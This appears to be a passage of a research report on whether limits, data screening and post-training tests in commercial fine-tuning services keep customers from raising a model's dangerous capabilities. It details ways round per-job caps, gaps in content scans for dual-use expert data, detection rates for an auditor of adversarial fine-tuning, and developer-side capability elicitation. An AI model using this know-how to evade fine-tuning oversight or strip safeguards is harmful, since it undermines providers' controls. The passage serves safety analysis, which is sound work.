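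An argument that relies on the list of tunable models should therefore state its date and which models and customer groups it covers. On 19 November 2026, a reviewer could have written that nobody outside Google had access to supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google's public service. By 20 November this was no longer true, and the argument for that model needed a score from Google's own unrestricted run.

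## Limits on training settings and methods

Even when a service lets customers tune a model, it limits how long training runs, how much data it uses, how many weights it changes, and which algorithm changes them. In the ceiling argument, a limit matters only if lifting it would raise the customer's score. Most of the settings on a service's job form probably matter little. The restrictions that matter are mainly on methods the form doesn't offer.

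The table lists the documented limits at three providers. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* covers the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells through its own cloud. The limits on examples, files and adapters that Google Cloud had published by December 2025 apply to its Gemini 2.5 models. Its newer models may have different limits.

| Setting | What it controls | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|
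| Epochs | Passes through the data | Customers choose. At Microsoft, tokens in the file times epochs may not exceed 2 billion per job |
| Batch size | Examples behind each change to the weights | OpenAI and Microsoft customers choose, up to 256 at Microsoft. Google's form has no such field |
| Learning-rate multiplier | Size of each change | Customers choose. Microsoft suggests 0.02 to 0.2, and Google's default is 1 |
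| Adapter size | Number of added weights | Google: 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and up to 8 for 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Microsoft offer no such setting |
| Number of examples | Amount of data | At least 10 at OpenAI and Microsoft. At most 50,000 for reinforcement jobs at OpenAI, and 10 million text examples at Google |
| Length of an example | Longest prompt and answer | 131,072 tokens at Google |
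| File size | Amount of data | Under 512 MB at Microsoft, 1 GB at Google |
| Saved copies | Versions the customer can go back to | The last three epochs at OpenAI and Microsoft. For reinforcement jobs, OpenAI keeps the three best |
| Training time | Length of one job | 720 hours at Microsoft |

### Epochs, batch size and learning rate

More epochs help until the model starts to memorise the examples, after which it does worse on new ones. Training reaches that point well before it reaches Microsoft's cap. A token is about four characters of English, so a file just under 512 MB holds about 128 million tokens, and the cap allows 15 epochs on it. With a smaller file, the cap allows more epochs than a customer would want.

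The batch size is the number of examples the algorithm averages over before it changes the weights. Larger batches make the changes steadier but fewer. Microsoft's service can automatically set the batch size to 0.2% of the number of examples, which gives 500 changes per epoch. At that rate, the maximum of 256 matters only above 128,000 examples. Even then, the limit probably does little harm, because adapters tend to learn worse from very large batches.

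A learning rate that is too high can damage a model's existing abilities, and one that is too low barely changes the model. Customers can set only a multiplier on a base rate. Microsoft's base is the rate from the model's original training, while Google Cloud's is a rate it recommends for the tuning job. Neither service lets customers give some layers a higher rate than others, as a developer can.

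A customer can find good settings by running several jobs and comparing the results. Trying five learning rates with three epoch counts each takes 15 jobs, and Microsoft allows 100 per resource (a unit of a customer's account). The search costs money, but small jobs are cheap, and the customer can test the settings on a sample of its data first.

### Examples, files and saved copies

Google's 1 GB file limit is tighter than its limit of 10 million text examples, because 10 million examples would fit only if they averaged 100 characters or fewer. If each example had 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 English words, the file would hold about 1,900 of them.

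Microsoft tells customers that doubling the number of examples can bring a linear increase in quality, which seems to mean that each doubling adds about the same amount. If so, going from 50,000 examples to 100,000 improves quality no more than going from 50 to 100, and a customer who can fill a 50,000-example cap loses little quality because of it. This is a vendor's rule of thumb, and Microsoft also warns that a large file of unsorted internal data can produce a worse model than expected.

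Where the training examples come from matters more than a provider's limit on them. OpenAI suggests collecting a larger model's best answers and training a smaller model on them, which makes examples easy to get for any task the larger model already does well. This doesn't work for tasks that no available model can do. For those, the customer needs human experts, and will probably run out of the experts' time long before reaching the provider's limit.

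OpenAI keeps only the last three saved copies of the model from a fine-tuning job. If a job runs for ten epochs and the model was at its best after four, the customer has to run the job again and stop at four. This costs some money but doesn't reduce the capability the customer can add.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns one list of numbers into another as the text passes through the model. In full fine-tuning, the algorithm may change every number in every matrix. Microsoft instead uses low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, which leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it:

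W' = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, A has r rows and 8,192 columns, and B has 8,192 rows and r columns, where r is the rank of the adapter. A reduces the input from 8,192 numbers to r, and B expands those back to 8,192. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the two can be added.

At r = 8, the count is:

- trained numbers in A and B: 2 × 8,192 × 8 = 131,072
- numbers in W: 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864, or about 67.1 million
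- share: 131,072 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.2%

(Google's token limit per example is also 131,072, but the two numbers are unrelated.) Doubling the rank doubles the trained share, so it is about 0.4% at r = 16.

The saving comes from restricting what the change can look like. For example, if r = 1, B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4), their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). With this B, the second row is twice the first whatever A is. Training can set the pattern and how strongly each row follows it, but it can't give the two rows unrelated changes. A rank-8 adapter allows eight such patterns at once, while full fine-tuning of our large matrix would allow 8,192.

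Google Cloud says that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and longer training. Its adapter sizes of 1 to 16 are probably ranks, though Google Cloud says only that the size influences the number of trained weights. OpenAI's customers cannot set an adapter size.

### What small adapters cost

The evidence on adapters has become more favourable since 2024. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models. They trained the models on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompts and answers in one set of runs and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in another. At the low ranks standard at the time, the adapters learned substantially less than full fine-tuning but did less damage to the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning made changes with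 ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those of typical adapters, which may explain some of the difference.

A year later, John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines found much smaller losses in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning, provided their rank was high enough for the data. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity, the adapter kept learning, but less efficiently than full fine-tuning. Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes, and they did worse when attached only to the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, than when they covered the rest of the model too.

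A rough estimate shows how much data an adapter can store. A network can store about 2 bits per trained weight, and a token of ordinary text carries about 1 bit for a model to learn. If a model has 500 matrices of the size worked out above, a rank-8 adapter on all of them has about 65.5 million trained weights, enough for about 131 million bits, or 131 million tokens. That happens to be about the size of the largest file Microsoft accepts. The figures for bits per weight and bits per token could each be wrong by several times, but a few thousand expert demonstrations of a thousand tokens each total only a few million tokens, well within the adapter's capacity. The 20 billion tokens of text in the 2024 experiment far exceed it.

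Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity, because each scored answer gives the algorithm perhaps one bit of information. Schulman and colleagues give an example with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each, which provides 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million trainable weights. In their experiments, rank-1 adapters performed as well as full fine-tuning under reinforcement learning.

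So a small adapter should limit customers little when they teach a model a skill through demonstrations or scores, and more when they try to add a large body of new knowledge. For a dangerous subject, that would hinder someone training on a whole specialist literature much more than someone with a few hundred excellent worked solutions. How far the commercial services fall short on new knowledge has to be measured directly, as in the benchmark FineTuneBench.

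This is less certain for a closed model for two reasons. The researchers chose the rank and placement of their adapters, while a customer has to accept the provider's placement, and poor placement would add to the method penalty. Microsoft says its adapters don't significantly affect performance but gives no measurements. The experiments also used open models that were smaller than the best closed ones. A larger model has larger matrices, so an adapter of the same rank has more weights, which is a reason to expect the penalty to shrink with size.

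### A cap per job is not a cap in total

Nearly all the limits in the table apply to a single job. OpenAI's customers can start a job from an already tuned model, so a customer with too much data for one file can split it and train on the parts in sequence. Microsoft calls this "continuous fine-tuning" and allows it for OpenAI's models.

At Microsoft, 100 jobs of 2 billion tokens each come to 200 billion tokens, ten times the plain text in the 2024 experiment. One subscription can have up to 30 resources in each region, and customers can copy saved models between resources and subscriptions. The 1 GB limit applies to files stored at any one time, and customers can delete files they have finished with.

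Running several tuning jobs in sequence may also get around the limit on rank. If the service merges each finished adapter into the model and starts the next job with a fresh one, two rank-8 adapters can make a combined change of rank up to 16, and ten can make one of rank up to 80. If the service instead keeps training the same adapter, the rank stays at 8 however many jobs the customer runs. The providers don't explain in their tuning guides which method they use, but a developer that relies on adapter size as a restriction needs to know.

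Providers also change the quotas. In December 2025 Microsoft allowed one running job per resource and 50 files. By March 2026 it allowed three running jobs, or five on its cheapest training tier, and 100 files. These quotas divide computing capacity among customers, so a provider has reason to raise them when it has more chips.

A customer who chains jobs pays for each one and gives the provider another chance each time to examine the data and the resulting model. A long chain on narrow data can also weaken the general abilities that a hard task needs. These drawbacks affect small customers most, and the per-job caps probably don't constrain well-funded ones.

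### Reinforcement fine-tuning

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service repeatedly samples answers, grades them and updates the model's weights. The updates use a policy-gradient method, which pushes each answer's probability up or down according to its score. A common version subtracts the average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25, so the good answer gets a push of +0.75 and each of the others a push of −0.25.

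OpenAI publishes a log entry from one step of a real job, in which the service sampled and graded about 500 answers with an average of 3,330 tokens of reasoning each. The step took 12 minutes, more than half of it spent updating the weights. At that pace, the job's 20 steps would have taken about four hours.

The same arithmetic explains OpenAI's warning about tasks with a 0% success rate, since four scores of 0 give the training no reason to favor any answer over another. Very low success rates are almost as bad. Suppose the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the service samples eight answers per prompt. A file of 50,000 prompts, the maximum, then yields 400,000 answers and about 40 successes per epoch. At one success in a million attempts, the customer would get one success every two or three epochs on average. Here the cap on examples does limit the customer, because a developer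 not bound by it could run millions of prompts until it had enough successes.

Customers can narrow that gap with two settings, the number of epochs and what OpenAI calls the compute multiplier, which controls how much computing goes into trying out different answers. Microsoft (2026) expects these two to affect quality most. It pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when the cost reaches $5,000, but according to its guide to the method, a customer who resumes the job faces no further cost limit. Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 by invitation only, according to the same guide.

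A better grader can also get past the 0% barrier. Suppose a task has five steps and the model always fails the last one. If the grader gives a point only for the finished task, every answer scores 0, but if it gives a fifth of a point for each correct step, scores can vary and the algorithm can learn from the differences. OpenAI's *Graders* recommends smooth scores of this kind over pass-or-fail ones. Someone still has to know which intermediate steps are correct, so expertise becomes the obstacle.

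Another remedy is to train the model on demonstrations until it sometimes succeeds at the task, then switch to reinforcement. OpenAI's customers can't do this, because OpenAI offers supervised fine-tuning only on the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. No settings page lists this restriction, but it probably hinders a customer with a hard task more than any of the numerical caps.

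Google Cloud explains that a reasoning model given supervised training learns from the examples and leaves out its thinking, the long reasoning it would normally do before answering. Google therefore suggests turning thinking off, or to its lowest level, for tuned tasks. This saves money when sorting documents, but on problems that need long reasoning it could cancel much of the gain from training, unless the examples also contain the reasoning.

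### What a grader can check

OpenAI offers a fixed set of graders. One checks whether an answer matches or contains a given text, and another measures how similar the answer is to a reference answer. A third runs Python code that the customer writes, and a fourth uses another model to score the answer. The customer can combine these with a formula, as in the security questionnaire.

The Python grader is the most flexible, but OpenAI limits its code to 256 kB, two minutes of running time and 2 GB of memory, with no network access. The environment includes standard packages for mathematics, chemistry and biology. These resources are plenty for checking a calculation but too little to simulate a company's computer network for the model to attack.

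Customers choose the model grader from nine OpenAI models, none newer than April 2025. A grader with less knowledge of the subject than the expert it replaces will reward answers that merely look right. OpenAI suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts to catch this, but few customers could do so on a subject where experts are scarce.

*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the set of graders as "decently general" and finds the service useful for safety research. Among its main limits, the post lists a default of four jobs a day and training on single exchanges only. The model gave one answer and received one score, and could not act, see the result and try something else. This is a serious restriction for a skill such as hacking, which mostly involves reacting to the output of the last command.

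Microsoft, at least, has since loosened the restriction. Its April 2026 advice covers training a model to use tools, and tells customers to treat the tools as part of the environment, set time limits and prepare the tools for heavy traffic during training. It also recommends graders that run on a remote machine and return a score over the internet, although Microsoft's reference guide still lists these as a private preview. A remote grader removes the limits on code, memory and network access because the customer supplies the computer.

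### Methods the services leave out, and Amazon's exception

The ordinary job form lacks some of the options a developer has. For example, a customer can't continue pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of plain text. OpenAI and Microsoft take supervised examples as conversations, so a customer could put plain text into the answers, but the data limits and the adapter would still apply.

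Customers also cannot write their own loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. They can only adjust the provider's formula, for example by setting beta in preference fine-tuning. Microsoft also lets customers give each of the model's turns in a conversation a weight of 0 or 1, and training skips the turns weighted 0. It is hard to say whether a new formula designed for a particular task would raise a score much, since the standard formulas work well for most purposes.

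Custom training environments are probably the largest omission. An environment is a program in which the model acts over many steps, such as a simulated office network or a software project with its tests, and receives a score at the end. Microsoft's tool support provides part of this capability. Amazon's Nova Forge service, generally available since 2 December 2025, provides more.

According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers can start from early copies of its Nova models, saved during pre-training, mid-training or post-training, and blend their own data with data that Amazon has selected. AWS says the blend greatly reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new material. Forgetting is the main weakness of a long chain of ordinary fine-tuning jobs, because a model trained only on a narrow subject risks losing general ability.

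Nova Forge also lifts the limits on reinforcement learning. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes scoring functions that run in the customer's own environment. Customers who need multi-turn conversations, or scoring that takes longer than 15 minutes, can run the whole exchange with their own software. AWS also sells a simpler reinforcement learning service for Nova models outside Forge.

Together, these options undo much of the argument from weaker methods. Nova Forge brings M_c, the methods open to customers, much closer to M_dev, the developer's own methods. Amazon still supplies the training recipes and runs the machines, and its announcements mention no custom loss functions. But a Forge customer with better data than Amazon's would have only a small disadvantage in methods to offset that advantage. Amazon would then have to base its case for safety on the Nova models' distance from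 the danger threshold and on its control over who uses the service. Amazon gives the detailed documentation only to subscribers, so outsiders can't check which limits remain.

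## Screening of training data and testing of the tuned model

Whatever training methods a provider sells, it can check for misuse by scanning the training file, testing the finished model, and monitoring how customers use it. How much these checks limit a customer's score depends on what the provider looks for.

### The scan of the training file

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which announced the service in 2023, states that the company passes training data through its Moderation API, a free classifier that sorts text by type of harmful content, and through a second system built on GPT-4.

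OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 kinds of content that the classifier covers, including hate, self-harm, sexual material, violence and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI measures accuracy on each by the area under the precision-recall curve. A stricter setting catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text, and this measure summarizes the trade-off across all settings, with 1 as a perfect score. Sexual content scores 0.950. Advice on illegal acts scores 0.747, or 0.725 when it also refers to violence or getting a weapon. The gap may be partly due to the test data, because rare kinds of content tend to score lower on this measure. OpenAI ran the tests on public data sets in 2024, so they don't show how well the classifier works on customers' training files.

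Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and lists four kinds of harmful content: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Customers can't change the severity level at which a job fails. The list has no category for illegal advice, computer intrusion, chemistry or biology.

Some customers complain that the scans are too strict. *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, says that OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini, although the same file had trained GPT-3.5 and the public classifier had flagged nothing in it. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* reports the same experience and asks whether OpenAI holds training files to a stricter standard. It probably does, given the second system. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes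 a job that failed because some examples were violent, though her organisation needed them to build a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on deployed models, but that approval doesn't extend to the training checks.

Outsiders can't inspect these files, and satisfied customers rarely post on forums, so we can't tell from the complaints how often the scans make mistakes. The complaints do show that strict scans lose providers business. A scan strict enough to stop every risky file would also turn away many people with a good reason to train on that material.

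### The test of the tuned model

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories. The table groups them and shows the closest category in Microsoft's list.

| OpenAI's categories | What fails the test | Nearest Microsoft category |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment | Attacks on people for who they are, and threats against anyone | Hate and unfairness |
| Self-harm intent, self-harm instructions | Statements of intent, encouragement or instructions | Self-harm |
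| Sexual, sexual content about minors | Arousing content, and any sexual content about under-18s | Sexual content |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Violence |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illegal acts | None |
| Advice | Guidance that breaks OpenAI's policies | None |
| Propaganda | Praise or help for an ideology that breaks the policies | None |
| Sensitive, highly sensitive | Sensitive data that break the policies | None |

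Nine of the 13 categories are also in the Moderation API. Each of the 13 has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many of the model's answers in any one category fail. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, but it tells the customer which categories failed so that they can add examples and train again.

Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model, using the same approach as for its untuned models, and checks the answers for the four kinds of harm from the first stage. In both stages Microsoft keeps only the verdict on whether the model can be deployed. This protects customers' data, but it leaves Microsoft with little to re-examine if it later learns of a risk it hadn't tested for.

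The result for the same training file can change over time. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and OpenAI failed the new model after passing the old one. Someone replied in the thread that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent such failures. Anyone who uses the test as evidence therefore needs to state which version the model passed.

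Some independent evidence suggests that OpenAI's measures work on ordinary fine-tuning jobs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at Canada's National Research Council tuned two small open models and GPT-4o mini on the same public instruction datasets, without safety-related questions. They then sent each model 440 unsafe requests. Tuning substantially raised the share of requests that both open models fulfilled, but lowered it for GPT-4o mini.

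According to the researchers' job log, OpenAI spent 13 minutes testing one new model against its usage policies before enabling it. A pass-or-fail test can't make a model refuse more often, so OpenAI probably also does something during training or filters the answers afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell which. Scores varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting point, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

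They also found that counting refusals doesn't show how harmful the answers are. When the tuned GPT-4o mini did fulfil a request for hate speech, its answers could be more toxic than the original model's, and included insults and a threat that the researchers never saw from the original. They point out that a refusal benchmark doesn't measure whether an answer is any good. If a model agrees to write code for a cyberattack and the code doesn't work, the benchmark still counts a harmful answer.

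### Monitoring in use

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system, introduced with GPT-5, that sorts customers' requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI can also hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and can block a single end user if the customer's software gives each user a stable identifier. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

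That is much closer to the dangerous capabilities in question than the 13 categories are. But OpenAI describes the system for GPT-5 and later models, while the models on its public fine-tuning list are older. The guide says only that OpenAI also runs safety checks on all tuned models, and links to the 13-category test. The selected customers who can use reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5 may be under the stricter system.

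Partway through the Canadian researchers' experiment, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's questions ask the model to promote political beliefs. They couldn't resolve this before their deadline, so they dropped those questions. OpenAI therefore does notice a fairly small number of unusual requests to tuned models, at least on a topic it is looking for. But it couldn't tell research from a real campaign, and it could also mistake a laboratory's questions about pathogens for misuse.

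Amazon uses a separate model to moderate the answers of its Nova models, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings*. Customers with an approved business reason can change which controls apply. OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science researchers who need fewer restrictions. Both providers judge the customer as well as the text, which makes sense when the danger of the material depends on who has it.

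### Data with harmless and harmful uses

None of OpenAI's 13 categories measures how much a model knows about a subject or how well it performs a task. The closest category, for illegal acts, is defined by what the text offers, regardless of accuracy. If tuning takes a model from poor to excellent at designing laboratory experiments, and the model still refuses openly harmful requests, its scores in all 13 categories can stay the same.

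Ordinary professional data can pass a content scan and still teach a model skills that can be misused. According to OpenAI, Cosine's record-setting coding assistant learned from examples of real software engineers at work. A record of how an engineer found and fixed a bug isn't hateful, violent or illegal, so a content scan would not flag it. But much of the skill in finding bugs to repair is also useful for finding bugs to exploit. Biology has the same problem, since developing vaccines and making a pathogen more dangerous require some of the same techniques.

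A stricter content filter wouldn't solve this, because the harm comes from how the model is later used, and the training text is the same whether that use is harmful or not. A provider could refuse all advanced biology and security data, but it would lose the customers with the best lawful reasons to tune a model. A narrower rule would need reviewers who can tell which protocols or vulnerabilities add real danger. Few people can do that, and a provider with hundreds of thousands of tuning jobs would need software to do it.

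Microsoft already has a test that would help. The leaderboards customers use to compare models in its catalogue include scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions about cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical security. Microsoft explains that a higher score means more knowledge of dangerous capabilities. The guide to its fine-tuning checks doesn't mention the benchmark. If Microsoft ran it before and after each job, it would at least detect any large rise in this knowledge.

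Such a test of knowledge couldn't show whether a model has become better at long practical tasks, such as working through a computer network. The provider would also have to look into the customer to interpret a rise in biology knowledge, because a drug company would be paying for that improvement, whereas no honest customer wants a rise in hate speech.

### An automated auditor

A provider could have a capable model investigate each fine-tuning job instead of relying on content scans and fixed tests, which are fairly simple tools. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built such a system for *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025). Their auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training data, the original model and the tuned one. It could read examples, have them summarised, question both models and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gave the job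 a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers tested the auditor on 13 models that they had tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks that had all got past OpenAI's existing checks, and the other five came from harmless data. For each choice of tools, the auditor examined each model 20 times, which makes 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs. It ran over 1,400 audits in all.

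The table gives, for three settings, the share of attack audits in which the auditor raised the alarm. Each setting allows a different share of false alarms on the harmless models.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data, both models and a benchmark it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
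| Every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The auditor caught 56.2% of attacks (last row) when it could read the training data and choose its questions accordingly. A fixed benchmark, which is roughly the kind of test providers run now, caught about a third as many on its own.

The last row also shows how fragile the result is. With only 100 harmless audits, a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. Allowing none cuts detection from 56.2% to 6.2%, or from 90 attack audits to 10. A design in which ten auditors each wrote a report and one more auditor weighed them looks sturdier. With it, Egler and colleagues detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, against 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. But every test uses the same five harmless models, which can hardly represent what a provider's customers upload.

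Suppose a commercial service runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs and 100 of them are malicious. At the headline rates, the auditor catches about 56 of the malicious jobs. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, or 999, so only about one flagged job in 19 is malicious. People could review about a thousand flagged jobs, so the auditor is useful for choosing where to look, but automatically blocking every flagged customer would be a bad idea.

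Egler and colleagues say their auditor isn't ready for a commercial service because attackers would still often get past it. They expect better results from looking inside the model as well as at its answers. *CANARY* (2026) looks inside the model and reports that, in experiments on invented medical advice, it found harmful examples at far lower concentrations than a classifier of the model's answers can detect. A provider can use such methods on its own models because it holds the weights.

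None of these results shows that an auditor could detect skills a model gained from tuning. Egler and colleagues told their auditor to check whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific and convincing, and whether it behaves badly elsewhere. One of the five harmless models was trained on data about the role of proteins in disease, and another on insecure code written for teaching. The researchers concede that the code could be harmful in some settings. But if the auditor had flagged either model for having learned too much, the study would have counted that as a false alarm.

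An auditor that tested for dangerous skill would need to discuss the subject. The researchers used Sonnet 4 because the safeguards on a larger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4, made it refuse to engage with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A provider could avoid this by using a version of its own model without those safeguards, but it would have to guard that version carefully.

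### What the checks do for the ceiling

Stanford HAI and Egler and colleagues both report that researchers have removed models' safeguards through commercial fine-tuning services despite the providers' screening. This weakens a safety case that rests on refusals much more than it weakens one that uses a helpful-only test to argue that the model lacks the capability.

Testing the helpful-only version is a good guide only if a model that has lost its refusals through tuning has roughly the same skills. *DataShield* (2026) gives some support for this, reporting experiments in which tuning on harmless data made a model more willing to comply in general but didn't impair its sense of what is harmful. So the loss of refusals seems to be mainly a change in willingness, which the helpful-only test already covers. A developer that has tested only the ordinary model, with its refusals in place, can't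 use this argument and depends on screening to keep customers from uncovering skills that its tests didn't measure.

The helpful-only test doesn't measure new skill. The scan of training data, however, can remove files that are openly about causing harm. The developer can train on such material in its own run, so it probably has an advantage on that kind of data.

Experts' solutions to ordinary problems in science and security pass the scan because nothing in them breaks a rule. A laboratory or security firm is also most likely to have better data than the developer on these problems, so the scan restricts customers least where their advantage is likely to be largest. The test after training doesn't fill this gap, because neither OpenAI's categories nor Microsoft's measure skill. Monitoring could still stop a customer who later asks dangerous questions, but by then *C* has already risen.

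A provider could narrow the gap by giving every tuned model a short test of hazardous knowledge. It could then run its full capability tests, and ask who the customer is, only for the few models whose scores jump. Most customers are sorting contracts or answering complaints, and their models' scores should barely move.

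## What developers do in their own unrestricted runs

The ceiling argument depends on *D*, a score from the developer's own unrestricted training. A developer that never trained its model on the dangerous subject has no such score. The most detailed public account of such training is Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss. OpenAI had a special reason to do this work because it was about to publish the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of such a release should test the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

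### OpenAI's run on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues trained a nearly finished copy of the larger gpt-oss model with the reinforcement-learning software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, once for biology and once for cybersecurity.

The biology version could browse the web, and the training covered its searches as well as its answers. The data came from public question sets, in-house sets (one built with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific) and browsing tasks from an earlier OpenAI product. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. So the researchers had o3, a stronger closed model, insert errors into existing protocols, and then trained gpt-oss to find them.

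The trained model did well on written questions, including a test of the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. It still fell short of human experts at finding faults in protocols, even after training designed for that task. For one of these tests, which was new, biologists wrote out 52 protocols from their own laboratory work that nobody could find online. Twelve experts with doctorates answered the same questions to give a human score.

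The researchers compared the trained gpt-oss with three other open-weight models and with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had already placed below "High". A model rated High in biology gives a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the know-how test but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four other tests, run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, it was about level with o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, even when R1 could browse. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

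Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the helpful-only o3, which they used as a stand-in for the most that an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its refusals. They didn't train o3 on biology as they had trained gpt-oss, and they say they lacked the capacity to do that for every comparison model. So the study has no score for a closed model with specialist training.

### The security run and its limits

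For cybersecurity, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately insecure program to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that held the solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

Training raised the score on those challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error. On five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

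They then tried supervised fine-tuning, the method that fine-tuning services most commonly sell. They collected successful solutions from an unreleased predecessor of o3 and trained gpt-oss to imitate them, but gpt-oss didn't improve, even when it reworded the solutions first. Sampling several possible next steps and letting the model choose the best one added little. None of these extra methods gained more than four percentage points.

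On this evidence, the developer's better method found almost nothing in security that the ordinary one missed. But all the methods used the same sort of practice puzzles. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training sets were small and contained no real vulnerabilities unknown to a program's makers. A security firm may have a collection of such vulnerabilities.

The researchers give two more reasons why they may have missed the model's best performance. They gave it only simple tools, although earlier work had found that software that helps a model track its progress and delegate subtasks can raise scores. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, so putting the missing documents back might improve the model more than reinforcement learning did. They had some evidence against the second concern, because OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained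 on about twice as much biology text, scored about the same as gpt-oss on biology once the researchers had trained it not to refuse.

Their measurements are also too coarse to settle a close comparison between a customer's results and a developer's. Some margins of error are several percentage points wide, and most tests are harmless substitutes for the dangerous task. *D* also means little unless the developer states how many attempts it allowed. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker on a live system would probably be detected long before that, but someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts.

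### What the run had that a customer lacks

The table compares OpenAI's position in the gpt-oss study with that of a customer using the services described earlier.

| | OpenAI's run on gpt-oss | A customer's fine-tuning job |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI holds them all and can change any of them | The provider keeps them. Microsoft and Google train only an adapter |
| Method | Any. The researchers relied mainly on reinforcement learning | Whatever the provider sells for that model |
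| Training environment | A browser and a terminal, with many steps per task | Fixed graders at OpenAI, some tool use at Microsoft, the customer's own environment at Amazon's Nova Forge |
| Refusals | The researchers trained them away | The customer starts from the released model, and the provider screens the data |
| Computing | No cap. The study assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget | Caps on each job, though customers can chain jobs |
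| Data | Public and in-house sets, plus solutions from an unreleased model | Whatever the customer owns that passes the screen |

Customers can have an advantage over the developer only in data, but a developer may not use all of its own advantages. For example, OpenAI could have continued pretraining on specialist text, which the researchers name as a possible source of further gains, but they chose to concentrate on reinforcement learning. Developers have to make such choices before a release date, while customers can keep trying for as long as the service offers the model.

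### What developers report about their closed models

No developer seems to have published a study like OpenAI's for a closed model. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compares what eight developers had reported about elicitation by November 2025. The comparison's criteria come from an EU code that names fine-tuning as one technique, so a report of specialist training would have been relevant to it.

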